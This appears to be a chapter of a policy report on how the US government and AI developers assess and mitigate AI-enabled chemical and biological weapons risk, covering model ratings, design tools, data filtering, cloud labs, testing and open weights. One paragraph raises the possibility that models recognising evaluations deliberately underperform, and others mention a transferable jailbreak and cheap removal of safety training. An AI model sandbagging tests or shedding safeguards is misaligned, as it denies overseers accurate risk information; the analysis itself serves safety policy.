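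By late 2026, OpenAI was stating its ratings more firmly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, reports separate tests for "High" and "Critical" biological ability, the top two levels of the company's scale. OpenAI rated both new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, High for biological and chemical risk, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026). So far, OpenAI has not rated its models Critical, the top level, for these weapons.

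OpenAI's October release of GPT-Rosalind-6 shows how the rating works. The model is a version of GPT-6 Astra for approved biology laboratories, with the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) but fewer refusals. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge written with Gryphon Scientific, it answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, just below OpenAI's 80% mark for High. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3%, mainly, it seems, because it refused three times as many questions. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a correct answer, because safety training may hide what a model knows, and Rosalind's score rose to 85%.

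After this adjustment, the model passed the threshold on three of four tests and OpenAI rated it High, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). OpenAI warned that the tests cover particular abilities and do not fully measure a model's capacity for biological harm. The method is sensibly cautious, but a model can be rated High because of answers it never gave.

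SecureBio, an outside group, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the model a score of about 61% on the virology test, three points above GPT-6 Astra. The model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two other biology tests, and SecureBio saw no "distinct step change". These scores leave out questions that the model refused, so they measure what it knows rather than what an ordinary user could get from it.

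Test results may also be harder to trust now than in 2024, when DHS could assume that a chatbot was not deliberately doing badly. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi noted that scores had fallen slightly on the tests for a High rating and risen slightly on those for a Critical rating. He doubted that the models deserved a Critical rating in biology but was not certain, partly because a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly on it. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated.

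OpenAI has also started to examine Callahan's frontier between digital and physical work more directly. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test by an outside firm, Sequitur Research, of how much of a simulated laboratory process GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own, using harmless organisms. A simulation is still digital, and whether a model can direct real equipment depends on the automated laboratories available to it.

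Most of this evidence concerns beginners. The same model could be more useful to trained scientists, who already have much of the laboratory skill that beginners lack. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. If Anthropic read their intentions correctly, people with relevant training thought a language model was worth using, but that does not show how much it helped them.

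## Biological and chemical design tools, scientific data and remote laboratories

Language models can explain how scientists design a protein, while design tools produce the design. The DHS report covered both and recommended specific federal guidance on the use of design tools, according to Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats*. It also made recommendations about scientific data, which developers need to train the tools, and about laboratories, where people have to make what the tools propose.

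### What a design tool does

Some design tools predict the properties of existing molecules. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shape a protein folds into from its sequence, the order of its amino acids. Other tools propose new molecules. RFDiffusion, from David Baker's research group, designs proteins that do not occur in nature. Chemical tools, such as the drug-discovery model that Collaborations Pharmaceuticals redirected towards toxic molecules, do similar work with small molecules.

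Developers train a protein language model to fill in amino acids they have hidden in known sequences. Despite its name, the model cannot hold a conversation. A model that fills the gaps well can also estimate how a mutation will affect a protein, even though it was not trained to do so.

Unlike chatbots, which learn from vast amounts of text, AlphaFold learned from the structures of about 200,000 proteins, which scientists had worked out by experiment, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). Design tools typically output a sequence or a structure, which means little to someone who knows no biology, so their users have mostly been scientists. But in a RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents built on language models could carry out initial interactions with biological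 tools, which could reduce the expertise a user needs.

Chatbots and design tools differ most in their safeguards. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can train it to refuse, filter requests and close accounts. Rivera (2025) explains in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, that design tools commonly come from academics, who tend to publish the whole model. Anyone can then run and alter a private copy, and the developer has no way of knowing how they use it.

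### Useful tools that often fail

DHS found that publicly available models help scientists design molecules and understand how proteins and toxins interact in the body, according to Axios' *DHS: AI holds promises, risks for biosecurity*. DHS also argued that AI makes it easier to experiment with designing new molecules, which raises the risk of chemical and biological attacks. But it found that some current models had high failure rates, made up output and produced data of doubtful validity.

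These findings fit together better than they seem to. A high failure rate matters because somebody has to make and test each design. If every design has the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *n* designs works is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1% of a tool's designs work, a user must test 299 to have a 95% chance of at least one success. If 20% work, 14 tests are enough. A pharmaceutical company can run either number of tests, but a small group with little equipment might manage only 14, so greater accuracy helps the small group most.

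DHS expected accuracy to improve with further development, although Axios added that some errors may be hard to fix because they are central to how the models work. If DHS was right, the progress that makes the tools better for medicine will also weaken a barrier to misuse. Some protein designers told a workshop in January 2025 that designs are not hazards in themselves and that finding one that works takes extensive physical testing. Rivera agreed that this describes current tools but thought that more reliable designs could soon reduce the testing needed.

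The fullest check on DHS's findings about biology was a National Academies study, which Biden had requested in the same section of the 2023 order as the DHS report. It appeared in March 2025, after Trump had revoked the order. The committee considered three kinds of misuse. It found that available tools could already design toxins, though the harm would probably be local. Tools could model only narrow features that make an existing pathogen more dangerous. No available tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one.

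Those judgements date from early 2025, and newer tools may have made them out of date. The committee also noted a "distinct lack" of empirical research on the security risks of these tools. Its terms of reference, on the National Academies project page, limited it to transmissible biological threats that could cause epidemics or pandemics, so it did not study chemical design tools. The best-known public evidence on those is still the list of untested molecules that Collaborations Pharmaceuticals generated.

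### Keeping sensitive data out of public databases

DHS recommended that the government develop criteria for the "tactical exclusion and/or protection" of sensitive chemical and biological data from public databases on which AI could train. The passage, quoted in FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*, gives the example of sequence information associated with toxicity or the ability to cause disease.

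Defense One describes the same recommendation as keeping data out of the public training materials of language models, but the quoted passage is about databases. Removing a record from a database denies it to every scientist who uses the database, while leaving it out of a model's training data affects only that model.

To carry this out, specialists would have to agree on which data are sensitive, and database operators would then have to withhold or restrict them. DHS could not compel these steps because its findings were not enforceable. Federal agencies could presumably set conditions for databases they run or fund, but a private or foreign operator could ignore them.

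Nobody can withdraw data that are already public, because anyone who has downloaded a database keeps their copy and developers have already trained models on public data. Callahan told FedScoop in May 2024 that a lot of information was already on the internet and that protecting it from AI would be "very hard". She wanted to protect data that were not online or not readily available to models, and mentioned the high-end subscription databases that biologists use.

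Some of the most worrying data may not exist yet, which strengthens her reply. The National Academies committee treated new data as an early sign of new abilities and recommended an "if-then" strategy. If researchers established clear links between viral sequences and disease severity, for example, the government would test whether models could use those links to design something more dangerous. The government could also decide who should have access to such a dataset before anyone published it.

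The other objection, that controls burden legitimate research, is harder to answer. Rivera points out that data connecting a virus's genes to the harm it causes are also critical for developing vaccines and treatments. Restrictions would favour established researchers, who can get special permission or build their own datasets. The National Academies committee wanted federal agencies to create more public data for training AI. The two recommendations are compatible if the sensitive category stays small. The word "tactical" suggests that DHS intended limited controls, but the published extracts do not show how limited.

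### Credentials for high-risk databases

DHS encouraged additional credentials for high-risk databases, which would require users to identify themselves before seeing the material. Callahan compared this to a know-your-customer check, in which an operator verifies who a customer is and why they want access. FedScoop reported that she also wanted journals with large stores of biological and chemical research to tighten their access requirements. When asked how academic organisations had responded, she declined to discuss the high-end databases but said that people generally supported controls on sensitive data.

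Rivera's preferred model is All of Us, a US National Institutes of Health programme that links people's genomes to their medical histories. It has a public tier and two restricted ones. For the restricted tiers, a researcher's institution must sign a contract accepting responsibility for its users, and each researcher must take training, pass an exam and agree to a code of conduct. Researchers must describe every new project but apply for access only once, which keeps the burden fairly low. The programme also provides computing resources for working with the data, which gives it some oversight of how people use them.

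However, All of Us exists to handle patients' data ethically, and most of its rules assume that users mean well and need to learn how to behave. Credentials should keep out a member of the public with no scientific affiliation, but not necessarily a trained scientist employed at a legitimate institute. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the people in the case that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 as "working scientists" and adds that Anthropic did not assert that they intended harm. People like that might well pass a credential check.

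Subscription databases are probably the easiest place to start. Their owners already know who pays them, so a further check would cost less than it would for a free database with anonymous users. But strict owners might lose subscribers to less demanding competitors, which is a good argument for common federal criteria.

### Leaving data out of a model's training

Some developers have taken a narrower approach, leaving data public but excluding them from a model's training. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, left viral proteins and other sequences of possible concern out of the training data for its open version. The training data for Evo, a genome model, exclude viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

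Filtering training data has worked on language models up to a point. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained on filtered data scored no better than chance on one type of question about biological threats but kept its general knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls filtering promising but lists practical problems, including high costs, filtering errors and the need to judge whether a text is harmful from its context. Training data for design tools should be easier to filter, because protein databases label sequences by the organism they come from.

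Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained protein language models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on all the available data and on versions of it without viral proteins. They compared how well each model ranked the effects of mutations that other scientists had measured in the laboratory. They scored each model by rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

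Filtering out viral data lowered the largest model's average score on viral proteins by 0.124 and left its score on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size, since the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 between the smallest and largest models with all the data but by only 0.071 without the viral data. Most of the drop from filtering came from a single family of viruses, the only one for which the researchers could be confident of any drop.

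The safeguard was also cheap to undo. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered models further on the withheld data, performance recovered almost completely, and the computing time cost less than $80 in the most expensive case. They estimated that reversing the filter on O'Brien and colleagues' language model would cost less than $100. According to Rivera, outsiders had already retrained Evo, shortly after its release, on the kind of viral genomes its developers had left out. He concluded that filtering works only when the developer also controls access to the finished model.

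That result weakens the case for filtering but gives some support to DHS's recommendation about databases. The $80 does not cover finding and preparing the data, which for proteins are mostly public. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models learned about a viral family mainly from that family's own sequences, so someone who could not get those sequences would find it harder to restore the ability. However, further training on permitted data also recovered part of the loss.

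The experiment was limited because the researchers trained each model only once and used a single type of model, which predicts viral proteins relatively poorly. They also measured skill with viral proteins in general rather than the ability to cause harm, and they said that no benchmark yet connects the two.

### Checking who uses the tools

FedScoop reports that DHS mentioned know-your-customer requirements for "high-risk tools and services". The phrase could cover biological design tools and software that plans how to make a chemical. A provider would check customers before giving them access, and could monitor their requests afterwards.

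This works only if a provider controls access to the model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can check each customer, as OpenAI does when it limits GPT-Rosalind-6 to approved laboratories. To check its users, an academic group that has already published its model would have to keep the next version private, rent servers, and build and maintain an interface, probably without extra funding. It would also have to decide which strangers to trust, which biologists are not trained to do.

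Withholding model weights would also limit legitimate users, because scientists often improve a tool by training it further on their own data. When DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* without its code, a group of researchers complained that even the peer reviewers had been unable to examine it. Users of the hosted version could submit only ten jobs a day and choose from a fixed set of small molecules. The critics warned that others would waste time rebuilding the model, as had happened with AlphaFold 2.

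The computing threshold for biological models in Biden's 2023 order is a poor guide to which tools are high-risk. According to Rivera, AlphaFold 3 took 1.38 × 10^23 operations to train, just above the threshold, while RFDiffusion took 2.14 × 10^20, about 470 times below it. But RFDiffusion designs new proteins and AlphaFold mainly predicts structures, so RFDiffusion arguably has more potential for misuse. Rivera wanted the government to identify dangerous abilities first and then base controls on them.

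For current tools, he concluded that checks on users would hinder legitimate science more than they would improve security. He works for an organisation in the field that the checks would hinder, but he did not rule them out. He expected riskier tools in the near to medium term and proposed that the Energy Department's national laboratories host them, with several levels of access. This would answer the objection that checks hinder science, and academics would not have to judge their own users. It would still bind only developers who agreed to take part, and a developer abroad could publish a similar tool without any checks. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development*, a RAND paper (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2025), found that practical measures against AI-enabled biological threats were generally underdeveloped. As of November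 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, the White House's newest biosecurity policies placed few obligations on people who only develop software.

### Laboratories for hire

DHS noted that access to a laboratory was still a hurdle for attackers. But it warned, in Defense One's paraphrase, that cloud labs, where customers operate automated equipment remotely, could allow the "stealthy" development of weapons components. DHS recommended more oversight of access to these labs.

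*Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) describes how a cloud lab works. A customer creates a profile with personal details, an affiliation and a means of payment, then specifies an experiment in the provider's software. The customer may send in samples or use the provider's materials. Robots run the experiment while the customer follows the data online, often in near-real time, and can adjust the instructions. At the end, the provider sends a report and sometimes a physical product.

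A malicious customer could use a remote laboratory instead of building one, which takes money and skilled staff and is hard to hide. Brockmann and colleagues thought that limited screening might not deter a determined customer who could conceal their identity and purpose. They considered states as well as terrorists, and a state could place its order through a genuine university.

They also gave several reasons not to exaggerate the danger of cloud labs. A cloud lab could help with developing and testing an agent, but it is highly unlikely that anyone could use one for military-scale production undetected. Customers still need laboratory experience to define an experiment and anticipate where it might fail, nobody can watch the work in person, and robots cannot yet perform every technique. One of their sources for these limits is RAND's *Mitigating Risks at the Intersection of Artificial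 Intelligence and Chemical and Biological Weapons*, which also responded to Biden's 2023 order. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that exaggerating the danger will alienate allies whom biosecurity needs.

On this evidence, cloud labs were a modest risk in 2025, but oversight would be easier to introduce while there are few of them. A provider is also better placed than most suppliers to notice something wrong, because it receives the customer's details and written instructions for the whole experiment, and could check both before the robots start. But recognising a dangerous experiment takes expertise, and Brockmann and colleagues found that new biotechnology companies often knew little about their legal obligations. Cloud labs also already operate in Britain, China, Canada and Singapore, where US rules would not bind them.

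### A responsible official in each laboratory

DHS's last safeguard applies to ordinary laboratories. According to FedScoop, the department suggested that biological laboratories consider appointing a responsible official to "safeguard the digital-to-physical frontier" that Callahan had described. The published extracts do not specify the official's duties. Presumably the official would review designs from AI tools before anyone made them, and would take concerns from staff.

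The idea is inexpensive and does not restrict anyone's access to data or software. It also places the check where a design can first cause harm, which is consistent with the National Academies committee's finding that AI tools do not necessarily make physical production easier. But DHS only asked laboratories to "consider" it, so they can do nothing without breaking a rule.

An official would also need a way to tell dangerous designs from harmless ones. Comparing a design with known hazards helps, but a newly designed protein may not resemble any of them, and Rivera recommended funding research on predicting what a protein does from its sequence alone. A university with a biosafety office could probably find someone to assess designs, but community laboratories, where hobbyists do genetic engineering outside universities and companies, may have nobody with the time or training.

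## Recommendations on testing, releasing and securing AI models

Laboratory officials can only check designs that people bring to them. DHS also wanted safeguards earlier, when developers test a model and decide how to release it. According to FedScoop, DHS thought AI companies' differing approaches to safety and "inconsistent access" to experts on chemical and biological threats increased the risk.

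A company without a weapons specialist may not know what to ask its model, or may not recognise a dangerous answer. It can then honestly report that its tests found nothing, while a competitor that hires chemists and tests more thoroughly appears to have the more dangerous model. Testing was still uneven after the DHS report. Gupta and colleagues cite STREAM, a 2025 project that compared developers' reports on their models with common criteria for chemical and biological testing and found that none met the criteria.

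### Standard questions and a cut-off

DHS recommended that the federal government write evaluation standards for language models, "consisting of questions or lines of questioning and thresholds for unacceptably dangerous responses". FedScoop could not tell from the report what this would involve. A threshold could be the point at which a single answer is too dangerous, or the number of dangerous answers at which a model fails. Testers would need both, because they have to judge each answer before they can count the dangerous ones. DHS wrote that the aim was "to improve the models", which suggests that developers would fix a model that failed, but not that they would have to withhold it.

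A harmless example shows how much the details matter. Suppose a baking contest for beginners wants to ban chatbots that give contestants too much help. The organisers ask each chatbot 100 questions and ban any that reaches a cut-off score. Some are recipe questions, which any cookbook answers, and others are troubleshooting questions, such as why a particular loaf collapsed. Chatbot A gets 90% of the recipe questions and 20% of the troubleshooting questions right, while Chatbot B gets 60% of both right.

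| Questions asked | A's score | B's score | Verdict with a cut-off of 70 | Verdict with a cut-off of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 recipe, 20 troubleshooting | 76 | 60 | Ban A | Ban both |
| 20 recipe, 80 troubleshooting | 34 | 60 | Ban neither | Ban B |

The organisers can reach four different verdicts on the same two chatbots, depending on the mix of questions and the cut-off. To know which is right, they have to find out how contestants do without a chatbot. If someone with a cookbook gets 90% of the recipe questions and 10% of the troubleshooting questions right, A adds nothing on recipes and 10 points on troubleshooting, while B adds 50 points on troubleshooting. The organisers should therefore ban only B, but they do so only if the test has mostly troubleshooting questions and a cut-off of 50. With mostly recipe questions and a cut-off of 70, they ban A, which barely helps, and allow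 B.

A CBRN test made up of questions about published facts would mostly measure knowledge that an attacker could find with a search engine, so a high score would be little evidence of uplift.

Chance matters too. B would get 60% right over a very large number of questions, but its score on any one set of 100 will vary. The standard error is:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049

The standard error is about 5 points, so any score from 50 to 70 would be unsurprising. If the organisers set the cut-off at exactly 60, they would miss B almost half the time. With a cut-off of 50, they would miss it about 2% of the time. Raman and colleagues therefore recommend that developers leave a margin of safety when they set thresholds. Using 600 questions would also help, by reducing the standard error to 2 points.

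Gupta and colleagues' study for Amazon shows the same effect with a real model. The model gave material uplift only in the radiological domain, but experts rated its teaching as expert-level in at least 10% of the plans in all four domains, which was enough to meet a looser criterion. The researchers chose the 10% threshold based on discussions with the experts. If they had chosen 30%, the model would have met this criterion only in the chemical and radiological domains.

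Experts can measure how much a model helps, but how much help is unacceptable is a policy decision that DHS wanted the government to make. But companies acted first. In May 2024, a month after DHS sent its report to Biden, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to define thresholds for intolerable risk themselves, as Raman and colleagues describe. The companies agreed to take advice from outsiders, but each could still choose its own questions and cut-off.

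### Outside testers, hazard reports and safe harbor

DHS wanted to extend the companies' voluntary commitments with a standard framework for testing by outsiders. Before releasing a model, a developer would let outsiders evaluate and red-team it. After release, potential hazards in foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other people adapt to many uses, would be reported, in DHS's words, "to accrue information".

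Common rules would let officials compare different companies' results, which they cannot easily do if every tester negotiates its own access. Shared hazard reports could also protect companies that have not yet found a problem themselves. *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report on open models by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, mentions a technique for bypassing the safeguards of Meta's Llama 2 that also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. If only Meta had known about the technique, the other two companies would have had no reason to look for it.

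The framework would need rules on who receives the reports, how quickly developers must send them and what counts as a hazard, and the quoted passages do not include these. NTIA also warned that outside evaluation might be hard to organise because testers use different methods and often cannot predict how a model might fail.

Outside testers also need to be able to recognise a dangerous answer. DHS suggested that the government train evaluators and red teams in CBRN threats, including specific high-risk materials and the ways attackers might spread them. Only people who had passed background checks or held security clearances could attend. The training would probably help small companies most, because they are least likely to employ a weapons specialist.

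The checks would mean fewer people could test models. Foreign researchers, academics without clearances and independent testers might struggle to qualify, and some of them are good at finding flaws. However, teaching this material to anyone who asked would create the danger that the tests are meant to prevent. The checks seem worth the loss, as long as other testers can still look for general weaknesses that take no knowledge of weapons to find.

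DHS also recommended a safe harbor, meaning protection from legal penalty for people who report a hazard in good faith. Callahan told Nover that she wanted people in laboratories and companies that sell scientific products to speak up when something "doesn't ring true". She wanted to protect those who did, whether they had noticed somebody else's problem or had "done something inadvertently to create a new novel threat".

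Protecting scientists who report dangerous designs they accidentally create with an AI tool lets the developer look for the cause. Without that protection, a scientist has a reason to delete the file and say nothing. The government then never hears about the tool, and the next user may make the same mistake or exploit it.

Callahan acknowledged that protection from civil or criminal prosecution "may need regulation". DHS could promise not to pursue people itself, but it presumably could not stop a state prosecutor or a private company from doing so. If the limits of the protection were vague, cautious people would still keep quiet, while others might report every odd result to be safe. The law would also have to stop people from escaping punishment for a deliberate act by confessing to it.

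### Release in stages and security for model weights

DHS wanted the government to support the development of "granular release practices" for source code and model weights. FedScoop quotes the phrase without a definition, but it probably means that developers should have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. A developer could first offer a model through its own website, then let approved researchers adapt it on the company's servers, then give a few institutions a copy, and publish the weights only if the earlier stages had revealed nothing alarming. It could also publish the source code, the instructions for building or running the model, without the weights.

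Widening access gradually gives a developer time to learn about a hazard while it can still act. A company that runs a model on its own servers can later block a user or add a filter. Once it has published the weights, other people have copies, and NTIA says that a release "cannot feasibly be reversed".

Staged release fails if someone steals the weights. According to MeriTalk, DHS recommended guardrails to keep governments and other actors from reverse-engineering sensitive model weights or obtaining them through loss or leaks. It suggested cybersecurity training and programmes to detect employees or contractors who misuse their access. Stolen weights are dangerous because safeguards are cheap to remove from them. NTIA cites researchers who stripped the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200 without making it less capable.

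Training staff gives only modest protection against a foreign intelligence service, which can recruit an employee or spend years trying to break in. It does even less to stop outsiders from reconstructing a model, for instance by studying its answers. To guard against this reverse engineering, a developer has to watch how customers use the model. For access to high-risk biological and chemical tools, DHS pointed developers to Secure by Design, a federal cybersecurity initiative that asks companies to build protection into their products from the start.

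### The dispute over open weights

Securing a model against theft is of limited use if an equally capable model is free to download. Some developers publish their models' weights. People often call these models "open source", although many of the developers keep their training data private.

Axios treated the DHS report as part of the debate over open AI models. It described large companies that profit from closed models on one side, and researchers and start-ups that want to study and build on models on the other. It said national security officials alarmed about open models were "echoing the report's argument" that these models would make it easier to engineer pathogens, but it did not quote the passage in which DHS made that argument.

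When Nover asked about open-source models, however, Callahan replied that DHS had "talked a little bit about open-source, but that wasn't the focus". She was concerned instead about the data that went into a model, because public data on biology and chemistry were already in both open and closed models.

The two accounts can be reconciled. DHS could have warned about open models briefly while focusing on other issues, and its recommendations on release practices and leaks concern weights without calling for a ban on publishing them. Callahan is the better authority on what her office emphasised. But openness affects content, which weakens her argument that content matters more. Without access to Evo's weights, outsiders could not have retrained it on the kind of viral data that its developers had left out.

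NTIA (2024) published its report on 30 July, about five weeks after DHS released the full text of its own, and favoured making powerful models widely available. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compares restricting weights, promoting openness without conditions, and a middle course of monitoring the risks while keeping the ability to respond. NTIA chose the middle course, concluding that the government should not restrict open weights "at this time" but should collect evidence and keep the option of restricting certain classes of model later.

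The argument rests on marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add to what people can already do with closed models and the internet. NTIA accepted that safeguards are easier to remove from an open model and that its developer cannot see who is misusing it. But it thought the size of the added CBRN risk was unclear, partly because people also get around the safeguards of closed models, and partly because a design is only the first step in making a weapon. It stated that no current model, open or closed, gave uplift over information on the internet.

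That last claim was too strong, because NTIA relied heavily on RAND's trial of attack planning, which was too small to rule out a modest benefit. NTIA could accurately have said that no trial had shown a clear uplift. It argued more convincingly that openness has safety benefits. It said outsiders need access to the weights for most useful testing, so open models let academics and nonprofits check developers' claims without permission. That serves DHS's aim of bringing in outside testers.

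The main objection to NTIA's advice is that evidence can arrive too late. If researchers discover a dangerous ability a month after a developer publishes a model's weights, the government can restrict later models but cannot recall the published weights. NTIA's policy therefore works only if somebody tests models thoroughly before their weights are published, as DHS recommended. The two departments' proposals were more compatible than the headlines suggested, but neither could make a developer wait for the test results. NTIA also argued that officials should consider capable biological design tools of any size, although the definition it used covered only models with at least 10 billion weights, and many of the tools that worried DHS were far smaller.

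### Who should do the testing

On the Washington AI Network podcast, Callahan said that the US government should give developers guidelines, codes of conduct, benchmarks and "things to look for" in their own red teaming, and that DHS was not recommending that the government red-team private models itself. She wanted federal specialists to share what they knew with the AI Safety Institute, which would put it into an unclassified form that developers could use but that would not be "a specific recipe or a laundry list".

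She did not explain why the government should stay out of the testing, though some companies had asked it to look at their models. One plausible reason is that a single set of guidance can reach every developer, while a government red team can test only a few models at a time. Another is that her office had little experience testing chatbots. Companies might also share more with an adviser than with an inspector, and testing a model might make the government seem to have approved it.

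The opposing argument is that the best test questions may depend on classified knowledge. Officials who know what real attackers find difficult can test for exactly that. If they have to remove sensitive details before giving the questions to a company, the company's test will be less precise. The developer would also be evaluating its own model.

By 2026, the government was doing much of what Callahan had advised against. In May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), successor to the AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, for a total of five developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that CAISI had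 completed more than 40 evaluations, and that developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. Specialists from other agencies take part, and some testing can be done in classified settings. CAISI has not said how many of the evaluations concerned CBRN weapons.

This arrangement resembles the pre-release outside testing that DHS recommended, with the government as the tester. It also lets officials use classified questions without handing them over.

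The closest match to the standard questions appeared in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 realistic chemistry questions whose answers could serve a good or a bad purpose. The company Scale AI developed it with the same government centre, by then renamed again as CAISSI. Experts chose the questions, and evaluators with doctorate-level knowledge reviewed them.

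Scale tested about 30 models. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best got roughly 67% right. Their judgement was more worrying. Scale expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern. Even when a model recognised that a question could have a harmful use, it usually answered. The benchmark tests safeguards as well as knowledge because measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this.

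DualChem still lacks one part of DHS's proposal, a score at which a model becomes unacceptably dangerous. FedScoop mentions none, and a Scale executive said that the government had to make the policy decisions. Scale keeps the questions private because developers' models learn widely distributed tests and then score well without being safer. This makes the results more trustworthy, but developers cannot use the questions in their own red teaming, which Callahan had intended them to do. The government may need a second set of questions that it can share with developers.

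### The comparison with online advertising

Online advertisers had promised to let people opt out of targeted advertisements, and Callahan said their self-regulation failed because of loose standards and a lack of enforcement. Standard questions and cut-offs would deal with the loose standards, because if every developer used them, a claim to have tested for biological risk would mean the same thing from each company. They might also help with enforcement. Callahan told Nover that companies could face civil penalties for breaking their commitments. A regulator would find it hard to prove that a company had broken a promise to take biological risks seriously, but much easier to prove that it had released a model that exceeded an agreed score.

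However, companies can refuse to make precise promises, and the more a promise might hurt their business, the more reason they have to refuse. Testing takes time while competitors release new models, and a cautious model may drive away paying customers. The same pressure led advertisers to interpret their rules loosely. AI testing is also harder for the public to check. Anyone could click an opt-out and see whether the advertisements changed, but testers have to keep dangerous questions and answers secret, so the public has to trust their summaries.

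Government testing in 2026 has the same weakness. Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy, reported in July in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI. In June, the Trump administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. If CAISI finds a serious hazard, the developer is free to disagree and the public may never hear about it.

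President Trump signed an order the same month that asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials finished the testing framework by early August but had still not published it in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the companies nor the government has to release the results or say who took part. It is therefore not known whether the framework covers CBRN weapons.

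Reporting after release also depends on what companies choose to disclose. When Anthropic revealed in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists whose work might have supported biological weapons, it made public the kind of information that DHS had wanted developers to report. To outsiders, a company that found similar misuse but didn't disclose it would look the same as one that found none.

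## Existing law, work between agencies and the choice not to seek new regulation

AI companies could decide for themselves what to disclose about misuse partly because the United States had no general law on AI. DHS acknowledged in its report that the federal government had no "overarching legal or regulatory framework to comprehensively regulate or oversee AI" (quoted in Riotta, 2024, *US DHS Warns of AI-Fueled Chemical and Biological Threats*). Several agencies each held part of the authority, which DHS thought made it harder to share information and to regulate. It also warned that many developers could struggle to comply with differing approaches to governing AI.

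DHS warned that AI could make "known limitations" in biological and chemical security regulations and their enforcement more dangerous. In April, Barr had described the problem as a "lack of regulations", but the United States already had such regulations.

According to Riotta, DHS found that regulations and export controls did not account for harmful genetic sequences created with AI. Many of these controls rely on lists. The federal list of the most dangerous biological agents and toxins has only 63 entries, according to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, and a newly designed sequence may not match any of them.

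Federal law also did not require DNA suppliers to check orders against a list. Biden's 2023 executive order, reprinted as the White House's *EO 14110* (2024), directed the White House science office to "encourage" suppliers to screen orders and agencies to make screening a condition of their research grants. Buyers using private money could still choose a supplier that didn't screen.

### The lapsed chemical security rules

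When Nover asked whether she had the laws she needed, Callahan said it "would be great" to have the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) back. Under these rules, a site holding more than a set amount of any of some 300 chemicals had to report it to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), another part of DHS. Sites that CISA judged high-risk then had to write a security plan and submit to inspection.

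Congress let the programme expire on 28 July 2023, three months before Biden signed his order. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked the bill. He said that the rules burdened business and that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had found much of the programme duplicative. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) describes a narrower finding, that six of the eight other programmes GAO reviewed had some requirements that overlapped with CFATS for certain facilities. GAO also found possible gaps, because the law exempted some sites.

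Four months into the lapse, Murray (2023), who ran CISA's chemical security work, described in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* what the agency had stopped doing. Before the lapse, her staff inspected about 160 sites a month and found security gaps at more than a third of them. They also checked about 9,000 names a month against the government's terrorist watchlist to help sites decide whom to let near dangerous chemicals.

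Murray thought CISA would probably have caught a known or suspected terrorist in those four months, which seems too strong. The checks had found "more than 10" people with possible ties to terrorism over the programme's lifetime. Ten in five years, for example, would be one every six months. But her point about inspections does not depend on rare events, and a site that nobody inspects may not know it has a problem.

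The lapse matters for AI because an attacker needs both a plan and materials. In the invented example from earlier, a chatbot that guaranteed the attacker a sound plan raised the overall chance of success from 3% to 5%. If weaker security around chemicals doubles the chance of making the weapon, the same chatbot raises the overall chance from 6% to 10%, adding four percentage points instead of two.

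CFATS probably had less effect than this on a lone attacker. The rules protected large stocks from theft and dishonest staff, and did not apply to someone buying small amounts. They would have mattered more against a group that wanted to steal large quantities of chemicals.

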